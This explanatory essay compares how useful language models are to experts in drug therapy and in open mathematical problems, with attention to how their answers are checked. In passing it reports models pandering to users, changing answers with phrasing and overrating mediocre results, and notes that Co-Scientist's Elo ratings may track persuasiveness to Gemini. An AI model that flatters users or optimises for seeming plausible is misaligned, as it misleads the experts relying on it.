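# Where language models are most useful to experts: drug therapy compared with open problems in mathematics

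## What is being compared, and why might it matter how answers are checked?

A large language model is an AI system that answers questions, writes arguments and can run tools such as a web search. Developers train it to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then reward it for good answers. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) lists everyday chores that scientists use models for: reviewing literature, writing code and tidying the prose of authors who write in a foreign language. More ambitiously, researchers and doctors ask models which drug might treat a disease and which treatment suits a patient, and researchers in mathematics ask them to settle conjectures, which are precise statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. In both fields a wrong answer can read as well as a right one, so a model's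 usefulness to an expert depends a good deal on how the expert finds out which answers are wrong.

### Four tasks

The first medical task is proposing a drug for a disease. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a Google system in which several agents built on the Gemini model generate, criticise and rank hypotheses. The team asked it for drugs that nobody had yet tried against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and that had no laboratory evidence behind them. One of its suggestions was KIRA6, a compound that blocks the protein IRE1α. Experts chose KIRA6 and two other candidates to test in vitro, on cells outside a living body. KIRA6 inhibited several leukaemia cell lines, and the other two had little effect.

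Evaluating a treatment starts from the patient instead. The same team gave Co-Scientist a list of clinical variables (demographics, genetic risk class, safety data, how the body processes the drug) and asked where binimetinib, an approved melanoma drug, might fit in leukaemia care. The system picked out frail patients who had already had many treatments, because of a drug interaction. Azole antifungals, often used in leukaemia care, interfere with a liver enzyme that breaks down several current leukaemia drugs. Binimetinib leaves the body by a different route, so a doctor could in principle prescribe it alongside the antifungal.

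In mathematics, a model may help to prove a conjecture. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it correct the next day.

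A model may also disprove a conjecture by finding a counterexample, a single case in which the statement fails. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one point into another using only addition and multiplication. Each such map has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near a given point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In July 2026 Alpöge announced a map in three dimensions for which this is false. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with the work that led to the map. It fits on three lines:

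F(x, y, z) = (
(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, yet the map has no inverse, because the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check this by hand. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for instance, xy is −3/2, so the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16, which is −1/4.

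### The case for drugs and the case for mathematics

One view holds that language models are more reliable, and attract less hype, when experts use them for drug therapy than for open problems in mathematics. The argument is that an oncologist reading a proposal for a new leukaemia treatment doesn't want to spend months in the laboratory on one that fails, and can often see within minutes that a compound is too toxic, that others have already tried it, or that its target hardly matters in this cancer. Oncologists can therefore reject bad proposals before anyone has spent much money or written a press release. Gottweis and colleagues did roughly this when they showed oncologists thirty top-ranked candidates and took five into the laboratory.

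A long proof offers no comparable shortcut. One false step can ruin the whole argument, and a reader may have to work through hundreds of pages to find it. In 2013 Harald Helfgott claimed a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is a sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument ran to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* dates its formal verification to November 2026, thirteen years after the claim.

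Even a sympathetic expert needs a long time to check a long proof. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) released a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been looking closely at it for months, and Vakil thought it was "so far looking good". About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found in the draft with the help of AI models, as Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The episode supports the case that models are more useful to experts in drug therapy, since months of expert reading had not settled whether the proof was correct. It also weakens that case a little, because models evidently speed up the search for errors as well as the production of proofs.

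The case for mathematics is that a computer can settle whether a proof is correct, while only trials can settle whether a drug works. This case rests on formal proofs, which are written in a language that a computer can check step by step. A long proof is much less of an obstacle for a computer than for a human reader. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checking program accepted the full proof in less than half an hour.

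Medicine has no comparable check. Gottweis and colleagues write that approval by oncologists, a sound preclinical rationale and strong results in cells do "not guarantee" that a drug will work in a living body. For example, a pharmacologist can quickly confirm the sensible point about binimetinib and antifungals. But an earlier phase II study (a mid-sized clinical trial) had tested binimetinib on its own in heavily pretreated leukaemia patients whose cancers carried a RAS mutation, and had found limited efficacy. Those patients overlap with the group Co-Scientist picked out. The drug may still help others in that group, or help in combination, but confirming the point about interactions would not establish that it does.

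Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of checks. Those who argue for drug therapy compare the easiest check in medicine, a specialist's first look, with the most laborious one in mathematics, a full human reading of a long proof. Those who argue for mathematics compare its best check with that same first look. Mathematicians also reject bad proofs in minutes, for example when the same argument would prove something known to be false. A drug that passes a specialist's first look still needs years of testing, longer than most referees take to check a proof.

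### Five things a check can establish

A check can show an expert that an answer is plausible, correct, new, important, or effective in practice. Answers have some of these qualities without the others more often than one might expect.

An answer is plausible if a knowledgeable reader finds nothing wrong with it on a quick look. A screening check is a specialist's quick judgement that a proposal is plausible enough to pursue, so it establishes only that the proposal is plausible.

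An answer is correct if what it states is true. A theorem only needs to be correct, and a formal proof establishes that, provided that the formal statement means what mathematicians take it to mean. A drug proposal also needs to help patients, and it may fail to do so even if it correctly describes the drug's target, its side effects and how it leaves the body.

Whether an answer is new depends on what other people have already published, so nobody can tell from the answer alone. When Co-Scientist reviewed its own KIRA6 proposal, it rated the idea moderately novel, noting that researchers had already explored IRE1α as a target in this leukaemia, though not with this compound. Lean can't check novelty, because it accepts any valid proof, including proofs of theorems that are already known.

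The importance of a result is even harder to judge, because it depends on taste. According to RAND, producing a correct mathematical result is not very difficult, and the hard part is finding one that is new and interesting. Researchers judge this partly by beauty and fashion. Many mathematicians also value a proof for what it explains. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who writes the blog Persiflage (2026) was delighted by the Riemann proof, then repeated a message for students that "understanding is the goal". By that standard, work on the proof is unfinished. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them, and put the Riemann proof last because it existed only as an enormous Lean file.

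A drug is effective in practice if patients do better with it than without it. Researchers usually test this with a randomised trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance so that researchers can credit differences in outcome to the treatment. In pure mathematics, the question of practical effectiveness often does not arise. For example, mathematicians long wanted to know whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. In a post of September 2026, Tao (2026) wrote that the answer would not radically change how people model weather or climate, because engineers already know well what their simulations can and cannot do. Two months later Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, relying heavily on AI, had a proof that solutions can break down, which is a major theorem even though forecasters do not need it.

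A formal proof establishes what a mathematician most needs to know, that the result is correct, but a screening check shows only that a drug is plausible, not that it will work in a patient. This is the main weakness in the case that language models help experts more in drug therapy, though it does not refute that case. Experts may still gain more from a quick, fallible filter than from a perfect one, if the fallible one is cheap and most bad answers are obvious.

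### Asymmetry of verification

The AI researcher Jason Wei gives the best-known account of why checking matters so much in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He starts from the observation that some tasks, such as Sudoku puzzles, are much easier to check than to do. The Jacobian counterexample is an extreme case. The check above takes minutes, but a search that tried maps at random would almost certainly have failed. The formula that Terence Tao gives in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) implies that a map of this degree would ordinarily have to satisfy 1,329 equations at once, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

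Other tasks take about as much work to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. Some are harder to check than to do. Verifying every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and Wei puts many scientific hypotheses in this group. His example is the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli", which is quick to propose but would take years to test for benefits in a general population.

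This example counts against the case for drugs, because a drug proposal has the same form. "Give KIRA6 to people with acute myeloid leukaemia" is also one short sentence, and it would also take years to test. A quick check in medicine can rule out a proposal but can't confirm it. A dietician might well dismiss the bison diet in a minute, and would probably be right to. But if the dietician found the diet reasonable, that would show only that it is not obviously bad, and it would still need years of testing.

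Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. An answer key, for example, makes a competition problem trivial to mark. Earlier work also helped with checking the Riemann proof, because Mathlib, the shared library of Lean definitions and theorems, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. The same is true of drug repurposing, which means finding a new use for a drug already approved for another disease. Such a drug has an established safety profile, so its testers have fewer questions left to answer, though they still have to answer the biggest one, whether it works against the new disease.

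Wei derives from this asymmetry what he calls the verifier's law, which states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He breaks "easy to verify" down into five conditions. The table applies them to a formal proof, a specialist's screening check and a randomised trial. The entries are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Wei's condition | Formal proof | Screening check of a drug proposal | Randomised trial |
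|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes, once experts accept the formal statement | Partly, since specialists differ | Yes, for the outcome chosen in advance |
| A check takes seconds | Often, though the largest proofs take hours | No, minutes at best | No, usually years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes, with more computers | As far as specialists have time | As far as patients and money allow |
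| The result closely tracks quality | Yes, for correctness | Loosely, for effectiveness | Yes, if the trial is large enough |
| Answers can be ranked from better to worse | No, a proof passes or fails | Yes | Yes, by the size of the effect |

Formal proof meets the first four conditions best. It fails the fifth, but this matters little because, as Wei notes, a developer can average pass-or-fail results over many problems to get a graded score. If the law is right, models should improve faster at formal proof than at choosing drugs.

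### Easy to train on, or easy for the user to check?

The verifier's law is about training, however, whereas the oncologist and the mathematician each have one answer and want to know whether to trust it. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), a blog post written from the user's side, sorts tasks by whether checking an answer takes less work than solving the problem, takes about the same work, or is a matter of taste. Proofs fall into the first group, given a tool such as Lean. Translation falls into the second, because the only real way to check a translated paragraph is to translate it again.

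A task can be easy to train a model on even when users find the answers hard to check. A developer with a thousand competition problems and an answer key can mark a model's attempts automatically. A mathematician who asks the trained model a new question and gets forty pages of ordinary prose has no answer key, and must either read them all or do the work of turning them into a formal proof.

Answers can also be easy to check one at a time but slow to check in the numbers needed for training. A pharmacologist can look up one claimed drug interaction in a few minutes, but training might require a hundred thousand such judgements, which would take thousands of hours. This is the best defence of the case for drugs against Wei's argument, because models may learn mathematics faster and still be more convenient for a specialist to use on drugs, where the specialist checks one answer at a time.

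The defence has a weak point, though. Wei observes that people can optimise virtually anything they can measure. Co-Scientist's default criteria for a hypothesis include plausibility, novelty, testability and safety, but not effectiveness, which no software can measure in advance. The system then uses hours of computing to make its proposals score well against one another. A specialist who finds the winning proposal plausible has learned less than it seems, because the system had already selected it for plausibility. The specialist would learn more from judging a colleague's rough idea in the same way.

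### Three predictions

If the case for drugs is right, drug answers should have a higher success rate than attempts on open problems. The success rate is the number of good answers divided by the number attempted, including failures that nobody announced. It depends on what counts as good. One of the three novel leukaemia candidates did well against cells, so the success rate is one in three if "good" means active in a dish, but unknown if it means helpful to patients.

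If motivated specialists reject bad proposals early, as the case for drug therapy holds, then false acceptances (wrong answers that pass the check) should be rarer among the drugs and treatments that specialists approve than among the proofs that mathematicians or their computers accept. The case for mathematics predicts the opposite.

Finally, if the case for drugs holds, announcements about AI-proposed treatments should be exaggerated less often than announcements about theorems, because treatments are screened before they are publicized. They should also need fewer corrections and get them sooner. Critics of AI in mathematics complain that publicity there comes before checking. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, which protests a 2026 event at Caltech where participants prompted models to solve research problems, accuses AI companies of racing to announce results and leaving mathematicians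 to verify them, unpaid, "in the weeks and months after".

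## When does a model's suggestion save an expert time?

An expert who asks a model for ideas usually gets some good ones and many bad ones. Asking saves time only if the good ideas save more hours than the expert spends checking the suggestions and following bad ones that pass the check. A short formula shows which of these three amounts of time matters most in drug therapy and in mathematics.

### The value of one suggestion

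Suppose an expert checks every suggestion and acts on the ones that pass. The average net value of a suggestion, in hours of the expert's time, is then

p·s·V − (1 − p)·f·L − c

Here p is the success rate, the share of suggestions that are good, and s is the chance that a good suggestion passes the expert's check. A good suggestion that passes saves V hours. The false acceptance rate, f, is the chance that a bad suggestion passes, and acting on one loses the expert L hours. Checking each suggestion takes c hours. An expert who ignored the model would have a net saving of zero hours.

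The table works through three cases. The numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves and are not estimates of how good current models are.

| | Drug proposal, screened by a specialist | Long proof, read by hand | Same proof, submitted in formal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, share of good suggestions | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| s, chance a good one passes | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| V, value of a good one (hours) | 100 | 300 | 300 |
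| f, chance a bad one passes | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| L, loss when a bad one passes (hours) | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| c, cost of checking (hours) | 0.25 | 20 | 0.1 |
| **Net value (hours)** | **+4.15** | **−13.9** | **+8.45** |

In the drug case, good proposals save on average 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 hours per suggestion. False acceptances waste 0.9 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.6 hours and checking takes a quarter of an hour, which leaves a net saving of 4.15 hours. In mathematics, good proofs save about as much, 8.55 hours, and false acceptances waste only 2.4 hours for a mathematician who reads by hand. But the reading takes 20 hours, more than the good proofs save, so this mathematician would do better to ignore the model. If the proof is written in Lean, a computer checks it and rejects any bad proof, so the mathematician saves almost all of the 8.55 hours.

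With these numbers, drug proposals have a higher net value than proofs in ordinary prose and a lower one than formal proofs. The drug result also depends heavily on L, the hours lost to a false acceptance. Each additional hour of L lowers the net value by 0.18 hours, so the net value turns negative once L passes about 43 hours, roughly one working week. The case for drug therapy starts from an oncologist who is afraid of losing months in the laboratory, which is far beyond that limit.

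Because the check takes so little time, the result depends mostly on whether a good proposal is worth at least about 2.25 times the time lost on a bad one. V could also be set higher, since a drug that works is worth much more than 100 hours, but V and p have to use the same meaning of "good". If V is the value of a drug that helps patients, p has to be the share of proposals that help patients, which is surely much lower than the share that do well against cells.

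Of the 100 drug proposals in the example, 10 are good and 8 of those pass the screening check, but so do 18 of the 90 bad ones. The check raises the share of good proposals from 10% to 31%, so most of what the specialist approves is still bad. Reading proofs by hand does only slightly better. Even if a reader catches 19 out of 20 bad proofs, only 37% of the proofs they accept are correct, because so few were correct to begin with.

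The largest difference between the cases is how often a model must be right to save an expert time. With the other numbers fixed, a specialist who screens drugs breaks even when about 5% of proposals are good, and a mathematician who reads proofs by hand breaks even at about 8%. A mathematician with a formal check breaks even at one good proof in 2,850, so even a model that nearly always fails can save time.

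### What the formula leaves out

The formal case assumes that the proof is already in Lean. If the mathematician has to translate it from ordinary prose, the gain disappears once the translation takes more than about eight and a half hours per attempt. Models increasingly do the translation themselves, as with the Riemann proof, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026), which proposes using Lean in other sciences, points out that strict formal checking moves all the sensitive decisions to the translation from human language into Lean. So f is zero only for errors inside the proof.

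Reading by hand looks worse in the table than it is in practice, because mathematicians rarely read a bad proof to the end. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a mathematician first skims each proof for 15 minutes and rejects 80% of the bad proofs and 10% of the good ones. The mathematician then reads only about one proof in five in full, and the net value rises from −13.9 to about +2.5 hours. If the mathematician rejects only half of the bad proofs, the net value is about −4 hours. Skimming has to eliminate roughly two-thirds of the bad proofs for the net value to be positive, so the result depends heavily on whether mathematicians can recognize a model's bad proofs quickly.

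Some suggestions also take more work to check than others. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that the amount of work depends on how new the contribution is, what evidence exists, how much the researcher knows and what would follow from a mistake. Better models can help with the checking, but they can also produce more material to check, or take researchers into fields they know less well. An oncologist can reject a familiar kind of compound in a few minutes, but may need an afternoon of reading to check an unfamiliar one. In the example, the value of the drug case falls to zero when checking takes 4.4 hours.

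Finally, V assumes that somebody will act on a good suggestion. A laboratory that can test only five compounds gains little from a sixth good proposal. Mathematicians can also run out of time, but adding computers to check formal proofs is much easier than expanding a laboratory.

### One mathematician, a year apart

Aaron Pixton, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, has written two assessments of how useful models are in his own research. In the first, *Large Language Models in Math* (2025), he found them helpful for writing code to test examples, for finding papers and for LaTeX, the typesetting system that mathematicians use. He found them unhelpful for proving things, for reading papers and for learning mathematics directly. His explanation was that models are much more useful where the user can easily verify the output. He can run code on an example he has already worked out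 by hand, and see at once whether a diagram looks right.

Proofs were different because the errors could be anywhere. Pixton observed that a human proof usually has a few points where a mistake is likely, and a reader knows to look there. In a model's proof, he had to suspect every line. In one example, the model split a problem into odd and even values of n, then simply wrote in the even case that n/2 is odd, which is false whenever n is divisible by 4. A reader skimming the proof could easily miss a step like this, though it is easy to refute once noticed.

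Pixton (2026) reports in *Large Language Models in Math* that by August 2026 he was using models fairly often, and he thought this was the year some conversations with them had become a net gain for his understanding. The main change was that they had become good "sanity checkers". When he was unsure of a statement, he could ask whether he was missing a simple counterexample or a standard proof.

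He describes the effort involved in more detail than the formula, which represents it with a single c. He has to write a self-contained description of the problem, and a serious reply can take up to three hours. But writing the description often clears up the question, and he tends to ask when he is about to take a break anyway. He can read the reply quickly if the model has found something simple, but if the reply is a long argument that the statement is true, he has to check it, which may not be worth doing.

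Even so, Pixton estimated that models speed up his research by no more than about 15%. Coding and searching for papers had never taken much of his time, and the main limit was still his own understanding. Models had not been particularly useful to him for solving problems, because they rarely succeeded on hard ones. When a model produces a long proof, he may not try very hard to verify it. He looks at the opening for a new perspective and often stops there.

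Pixton is one mathematician, and he expects other people's experience to differ a lot. His view of models as problem solvers may already be out of date, but his other reason is likely to last longer. Many of his problems take the form "find a good formula for X", and Lean can check whether a formula is correct but not whether it is good. The formal column of the table therefore doesn't describe the whole job for this kind of mathematics.

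### A physicist and his verifiers

The physicist Steve Hsu tried to lower f by having models check each other. In *How useful is AI for research?*, Hsu (2026) recalls testing whether GPT-5 understood a paper he wrote in 2014 on nonlinear quantum mechanics, a modified form of quantum theory. The model also suggested a way to investigate whether such a modification conflicts with relativity, which became the core of a paper in *Physics Letters B*.

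Hsu compares the models to a "brilliant colleague who is also unreliable". Some of their errors were slips in calculation, but the more dangerous ones were wrong ideas in persuasive prose, and a few sophisticated-looking links to distant fields sent him on "wild goose chases". He therefore has one copy of a model produce a derivation and another copy, told to be sceptical, check it. He often uses several checkers, sometimes from different model families, because different systems fail in different ways. As evidence that this works, he cites a procedure by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang in which models checked and refined their own answers. Models using it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whereas they typically solved one without it.

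Hsu's own paper, *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025), is a less encouraging example. GPT-5 proposed a criterion that was supposed to show whether a theory is consistent with relativity. Oppenheim argues in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it instead tests whether the theory's Hamiltonian, which governs how a system changes over time, is local. *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026) also rejects Hsu's main conclusion. Hsu wrote in his acknowledgements that he had used three models, primarily to check results, format the text and explore related work, and that he had checked all aspects of the paper himself.

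If the critics are right, an expert author, several models and the journal's referees all missed a basic error. Adding checkers lowers f much only if they make different mistakes, and a persuasive wrong idea can mislead all of them. Hsu himself has warned that even experts can miss a model's mistakes, according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*.

### Does checking cancel the time saved?

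Some scientists say that checking a model's output can take as much time as the model saves. Anthropic (2025) used an AI interviewer to question 125 scientists and found that trust and reliability were the main barrier to using AI in 79% of the interviews. One mathematician said that after verifying the output, "it basically ends up being the same" amount of time. An information security researcher thought that having to confirm every detail defeated the purpose of using an AI agent. The interviews are a year old, lasted 10 to 15 minutes each, and involved people from crowdworking platforms, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

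A larger and newer survey suggests that, for most users, checking AI outputs takes up only part of the time saved. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Those who saved time with AI saved nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89% of these scientists spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

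These figures warrant caution. Scientists estimated their own savings, and the average covers only people who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). The scientists also came from online panels, which Hall points out may overrepresent frequent AI users.

The comparison between fields is more relevant here, and it counts against the case for drugs. Gamble (2026), who interviewed survey co-lead Mihai Codreanu for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports that researchers in health and life sciences spent the highest share of their saved time on validation. Checking in those fields can mean a laboratory test, whereas in mathematics it means reviewing a proof or some code. The high share suggests that health and life scientists can't stop at a first look, though it doesn't show that a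 specialist's first look is slow. In the whole sample, 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and another plausible idea is worth less to a scientist with a backlog than the formula assumes.

*Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) reports interviews with people who work on drug development. They mostly used AI to write search queries and to get a first overview of a topic. One said that queries had become much faster to write, but that reading the papers still took the most time. Others encountered invented publications, wrong citations and inaccurate summaries, and found it hard to tell which summaries were accurate without a link from each claim to its source. A quarter of an hour is therefore a reasonable amount of time to spend on a screening check only if the specialist already knows the relevant facts or can trust the model's references.

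Scientists can save a lot of time with a model they don't fully trust. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), climate scientists wrote an assessment with an AI assistant. All of them reported working at least twice as fast, and 62% reported a lower mental burden, though 31% reported a higher one. None of them fully trusted the assistant, and they wrote most of the final text themselves.

Scientists also seem to put their effort where they think it matters. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. This figure excludes checking done outside the chat, such as at a blackboard or in a laboratory.

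All of this evidence relies on what scientists said or typed. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) instead reports a randomised trial that measured output, though in a different field. Anthropic offered its coding agent, Claude Code, to 400 social scientists picked at random from those it had recruited. Over the next six months, they began 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still lead to some. The result so far is what one would expect if the slow steps come after a project begins.

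### What motivation adds

The case for drug therapy assumes that specialists are motivated to find mistakes. An oncologist who would have to run the failed experiment has a reason to look for them, but also wants a treatment for the disease and so may hope the answer is true. In the formula, checking more carefully raises c and lowers f, while hoping the answer is true raises f.

Suppose the specialist in the invented drug case spends an hour on each proposal instead of a quarter of an hour, and this halves the rate of false acceptance to 0.1. The net value rises from 4.15 to 5.2 hours. If the specialist still spends a quarter of an hour but hope doubles the rate to 0.4, the value falls to 0.55 hours. It falls slightly below zero if the hopeful specialist spends the full hour mostly looking for reasons to believe the proposal. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice against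 one's own better judgement, could raise the rate of false acceptance even in a specialist with no stake in the answer.

Models may encourage an expert's hope that an idea will work. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws on four attempts at autonomous research, warns that models tend to mistake errors for meaningful results and to be too optimistic about mediocre ones. A chemical engineer told Anthropic that AI panders to users and changes its answer depending on how they phrase the question. An oncologist who asks why a drug should work may therefore get a more convincing case for it than one who asks why it should fail.

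Experts who care about a result can also lose time without accepting a wrong answer. Pixton asked a model to prove a statement by an approach he had suggested. The first of the proof's four steps contained a small observation that he had missed. The other three relied on believable lemmas (intermediate results) with sketchy or incorrect justifications. Because he cared about the statement, he spent a few days trying to understand the lemmas and get the model to repair them before he replaced them with a better argument of his own. He concluded that he should have taken the observation and ignored the rest.

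A mathematician's hopes don't affect whether Lean accepts a proof, so motivation can't raise f when Lean does the checking, though it can still waste days before the proof reaches Lean. In drug screening, how much motivation helps depends on who bears the consequences of a mistake. Oncologists who will run the experiments themselves have the strongest reason to be strict. A company that gains from an announcement while other people do the checking, as the Mathathon letter alleges of AI companies in mathematics, has much less reason.

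## How do language models propose drug treatments, and how do specialists screen them?

A language model can name a drug for almost any disease in seconds, so systems built to propose treatments use most of their computing to decide which candidates to discard. Specialists see only the short list that remains. How much weight their approval deserves depends on what the software has already removed and how often drugs chosen another way would have passed the same laboratory tests.

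### How Co-Scientist produces a short list

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a goal in ordinary language, such as finding an approved drug that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. The system turns the goal into constraints and criteria for judging answers, and a supervising agent assigns tasks to six kinds of specialised agent. In the study by Gottweis and colleagues, all of them ran on Gemini 2.0 with different instructions.

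The Generation agent searches the web for papers and builds hypotheses on what it finds. It can also write out a debate between imaginary experts, or list assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were true. The Reflection agent then reviews the hypotheses. Its first review uses no outside tools and is meant to discard flawed or familiar ideas quickly. Hypotheses that survive get a full review with a literature search, and the agent may also split a hypothesis into its assumptions and judge each separately. If an assumption is wrong, the agent decides whether the hypothesis depends on it or can be repaired. The team tested what each part of the system contributed and found that web search at this stage prevented ideas that seemed new but were implausible.

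A Ranking agent runs a tournament among the surviving hypotheses. Each starts with an Elo rating of 1,200, on the kind of scale that chess players use. In a match, the model compares two hypotheses and picks a winner, which gains points at the loser's expense. In the standard version of Elo, a hypothesis with rating R₁ should beat one with rating R₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

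A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. The system compares leading hypotheses through a debate over several turns, but gives weaker ones a single quick comparison to save computation. A Proximity agent groups hypotheses by similarity so that the system can remove duplicates and match similar ones against each other.

The Evolution agent then revises the leading ideas by adding evidence, combining two ideas or simplifying one to make it easier to test. Finally, a Meta-review agent summarises recurring criticisms, and the system adds this summary to every agent's instructions for the next round. Nobody retrains the model between rounds, so the system keeps what it learns about the problem only in the text it passes from one round to the next.

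Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose as the system spent more time on them. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it would be in chess, where ratings depend on games won. Here Gemini chooses the winning hypothesis, so a rising rating could mean that the hypotheses are getting better or that they are becoming more persuasive to Gemini.

The team also asked biomedical experts to rank the output of four systems on 11 goals the experts had written. Co-Scientist came first, with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Random rankings would have given each system an average of about 2.5, so the lead was small. The team says the evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions.

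### From 2,300 drugs to eight

For the cancer study, the team restricted Co-Scientist to 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, which makes 78,200 possible pairs, too many for a panel of oncologists to review. Six oncologists rated 78 proposals, and the team warned that pre-screening may have raised the ratings. A good average rating therefore shows that the model and the filters together can produce proposals that oncologists like, but not how good the model's typical proposal is.

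Oncologists chose five of the thirty top-ranked candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia. They looked for drugs that act on several processes at once, especially inflammation, metabolism and uncontrolled cell growth, because these processes seem to help the leukaemia return or resist treatment. They also wanted laboratory evidence that the mechanism matters in this disease. They chose binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, which inhibited leukaemia cells in vitro, and pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate, which did not. Secondary accounts misreport some of these numbers. For example, the American Association for Cancer Research's *Eye on AI* describes a panel of 30 experts, but thirty was the number of candidates.

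Researchers usually report a drug's potency in vitro as its IC50, the concentration that produces half the maximum inhibition, so a lower IC50 means a more potent drug. Binimetinib had a strong result for an in vitro test, with an IC50 as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the four leukaemia cell lines and a much higher one in TK6, a non-leukaemic control line.

The two statins show how little a specialist can infer from a drug's class. Cerivastatin and pravastatin both lower cholesterol by blocking the same enzyme, yet only cerivastatin worked here. Its maker, Bayer, withdrew it from sale in 2001 after patients died from muscle breakdown. Researchers may still learn something about leukaemia from cerivastatin, but it lacks the main attraction of a repurposed drug, which is an established record of safety.

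KIRA6 came from a second list, for which the team withheld outside help such as expert feedback and scores from DepMap, a database of the genes that cancer cells need to survive. The two candidates tested alongside it, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, failed. KIRA6 worked much better in some cells than in others.

| Cell line | IC50 of KIRA6 (nanomolar) | Sensitivity compared with the control line |
|---|---|---|
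| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 | 18 times as sensitive |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 | 1.25 times as sensitive |
| TK6 (control) | 180 | – |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 | about one-fifth as sensitive |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 | about one-tenth as sensitive |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap for KG-1a and suggest that KIRA6 may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells. They may be right, but in two of the four leukaemia lines, a concentration high enough to halve the cancer's growth would damage the control cells more than the cancer. An oncologist looking for a general leukaemia drug would therefore consider KIRA6 a failure, though it would be a success as a lead for a particular subtype. The other two candidates had little effect on MOLM-13, but KIRA6 was also weakest on that line, so they might have looked better on KG-1a.

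KIRA6 is also a laboratory compound that no regulator has approved for any disease, so it doesn't fit the usual definition of drug repurposing. Anyone developing it would have to establish its safety from the beginning.

Finally, the team tested seven combinations that Co-Scientist had proposed for synergy, meaning that the drugs do more together than their separate effects would predict. Most were synergistic in MOLM-13 cells, but the results were mixed in KG-1a cells, where some of the drugs worked against each other. A specialist who approved a combination because of its mechanism could therefore be right about one patient's leukaemia but wrong about another's.

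In the single-drug tests, three out of five drugs and one out of three were active, which makes four out of eight in total. If "good" means active against at least one leukaemia line, this is the share of approved proposals that turned out to be good in the formula from the previous section, and it is higher than the 31% in the invented example. These results are not enough to estimate s or f, the chances that a good or a bad proposal passes the specialist's check. That would also require testing the proposals that the oncologists turned down. If half of those were active too, the screening would not have raised the share of good proposals.

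### Robin and the blind spot of an automated analysis

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built Robin, a system that also analyses the experimental results and uses them to propose more drugs. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of irreversible sight loss in rich countries. Robin coordinates three agents. Crow writes short summaries of the literature, Falcon writes long reports, and Finch analyses data by writing and running code.

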